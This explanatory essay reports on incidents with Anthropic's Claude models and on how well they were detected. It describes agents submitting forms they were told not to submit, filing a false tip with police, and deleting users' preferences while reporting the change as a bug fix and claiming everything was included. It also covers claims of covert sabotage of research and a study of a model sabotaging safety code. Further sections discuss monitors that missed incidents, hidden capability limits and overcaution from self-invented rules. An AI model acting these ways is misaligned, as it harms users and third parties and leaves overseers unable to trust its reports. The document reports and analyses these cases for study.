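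- **Ignored instructions.** Haiku 4.5 was supposed to fill in online forms but stop before submitting them. It submitted several, apparently because it expected another confirmation page.
- **Invented evidence.** On a police page about an unsolved homicide, Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip from someone who supposedly remembered seeing a person matching the description. The page described no suspect.

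Anthropic interprets the last case as Claude producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. Misreporting can also be deliberate, and Anthropic has separately published case studies on its Alignment Science Blog of agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript.

A list of cases is weak evidence of how often Claude behaves this way. Anthropic runs each evaluation task hundreds to thousands of times, partly to bring out rare behaviour, so one bad action may come from a very large number of runs. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the company described the cases as having "minimal real-world impact". The Philadelphia police, however, called the delay in their case unacceptable, since Anthropic did not find the tip of 18 July until 28 September. The tip had never reached investigators because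 the department's system had marked it as spam.

Anthropic then cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its safeguards and monitoring worked. The Trump administration announced that AI companies must notify affected parties of such incidents.

### The sabotage claims of November

In late November, users began accusing Claude of secretly degrading their machine-learning work. Pietro Schirano, an entrepreneur who does contract work for Anthropic, said on 24 November that Claude tried to sabotage AI research at every stage. Others soon posted examples, and Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) describes two.

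A developer known as Astropulse compared two image models, one built with help from Claude and the other with help from a Google model. The one built with Claude was still producing broken images after 24,000 training steps, while the other produced clean ones after 4,000. He said that Claude had ignored explicit instructions and built something different from what it described, although the tests had passed. A single pair of training runs isn't enough evidence to tell sabotage from poor design.

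The other, more detailed example comes from Keeper, a matchmaking company. By Keeper's account, its machine-learning lead told Claude to keep all members' stated preferences about looks unless they hurt accuracy. Claude agreed, but within two hours its helper agents had excluded ethnicity and skin tone. A reviewing agent later said that a person should decide. Another agent deleted the skin-tone preferences anyway, and Claude reported this as a bug fix. In November, Claude drafted a message assuring the lead that every preference was included. Keeper's chief executive, Jake Kozloski, published excerpts from the records, but the timeline is a summary by a rival Google model that he had asked to look for sabotage by Claude.

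Edwin Arbus of Anthropic's communications team replied that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work", according to El Observador's Spanish-language article *Anthropic niega que Claude “sabotee” trabajos*. He attributed much of the behaviour to excessive caution, in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it made up during a long task. That explanation would fit Keeper's account of how the exclusion spread, but it would not excuse the inaccurate reports. Drew Breunig, the founder of a software company, pointed out that Claude's admissions prove nothing, because a model confronted after a disappointing session usually apologises.

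Anthropic does confirm that it trained Fable 5.2 to be less capable at certain tasks that could directly speed up AI development, such as improving the architecture of language models, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic nie que son IA Claude soit entraînée à saboter le travail*. It says that this does not secretly alter answers and leaves ordinary machine-learning research unaffected. It also admits that in June it placed hidden limits on Fable 5. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) reports that the model was to perform worse for people developing frontier AI without telling them. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called losing access in this way "appalling" in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). Anthropic apologised and dropped the hidden limits on 10 June. Such requests should now lead to an open refusal or a visible switch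 to a weaker model.

The evidence for deliberate sabotage since then comes from the accusers, and some of it is based on AI models' responses to them. Sabotage is still plausible. MPost's *Anthropic Study Reveals Claude AI Developing Deceptive Behaviors Without Explicit Training* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks sabotaged safety-research code in 12% of trials.

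If the charge is true, Claude can already underperform covertly in the way that Anthropic's safeguards are meant to contain. Even if it is false, experienced developers could not tell whether a bad result came from sabotage, excessive caution or an honest mistake. An alignment researcher would have the same difficulty with a failed experiment, and might drop a good method because Claude had implemented it badly. The June episode makes a denial harder to accept, because Anthropic had shown it was willing to degrade research help without telling the user.

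### Whether anyone would notice

Detection arguably worked. In February, staff noticed that Mythos Preview had begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer during training, and they undid three days of training to remove the habit. The July review found three breaches within a day. A later search of roughly 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. The models involved had not tried to hide their actions, and Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch such behaviour.

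But Anthropic detected most of this late. The January breach went unnoticed until August, and the earliest of the other three dated from April. Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and its first search missed the January case. The two victims it could reach in July had noticed nothing either. Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Its tests of new monitors that read a model's reasoning showed that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they also treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true.

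Both readings fit the record, but the delays matter more for research. Anthropic could search millions of transcripts for web addresses and other signs of internet access, but a flawed experiment leaves no such trace. By the time Anthropic found the January breach, it had released several newer models. A wrong alignment result that went undetected for as long could have influenced how all of them were trained.
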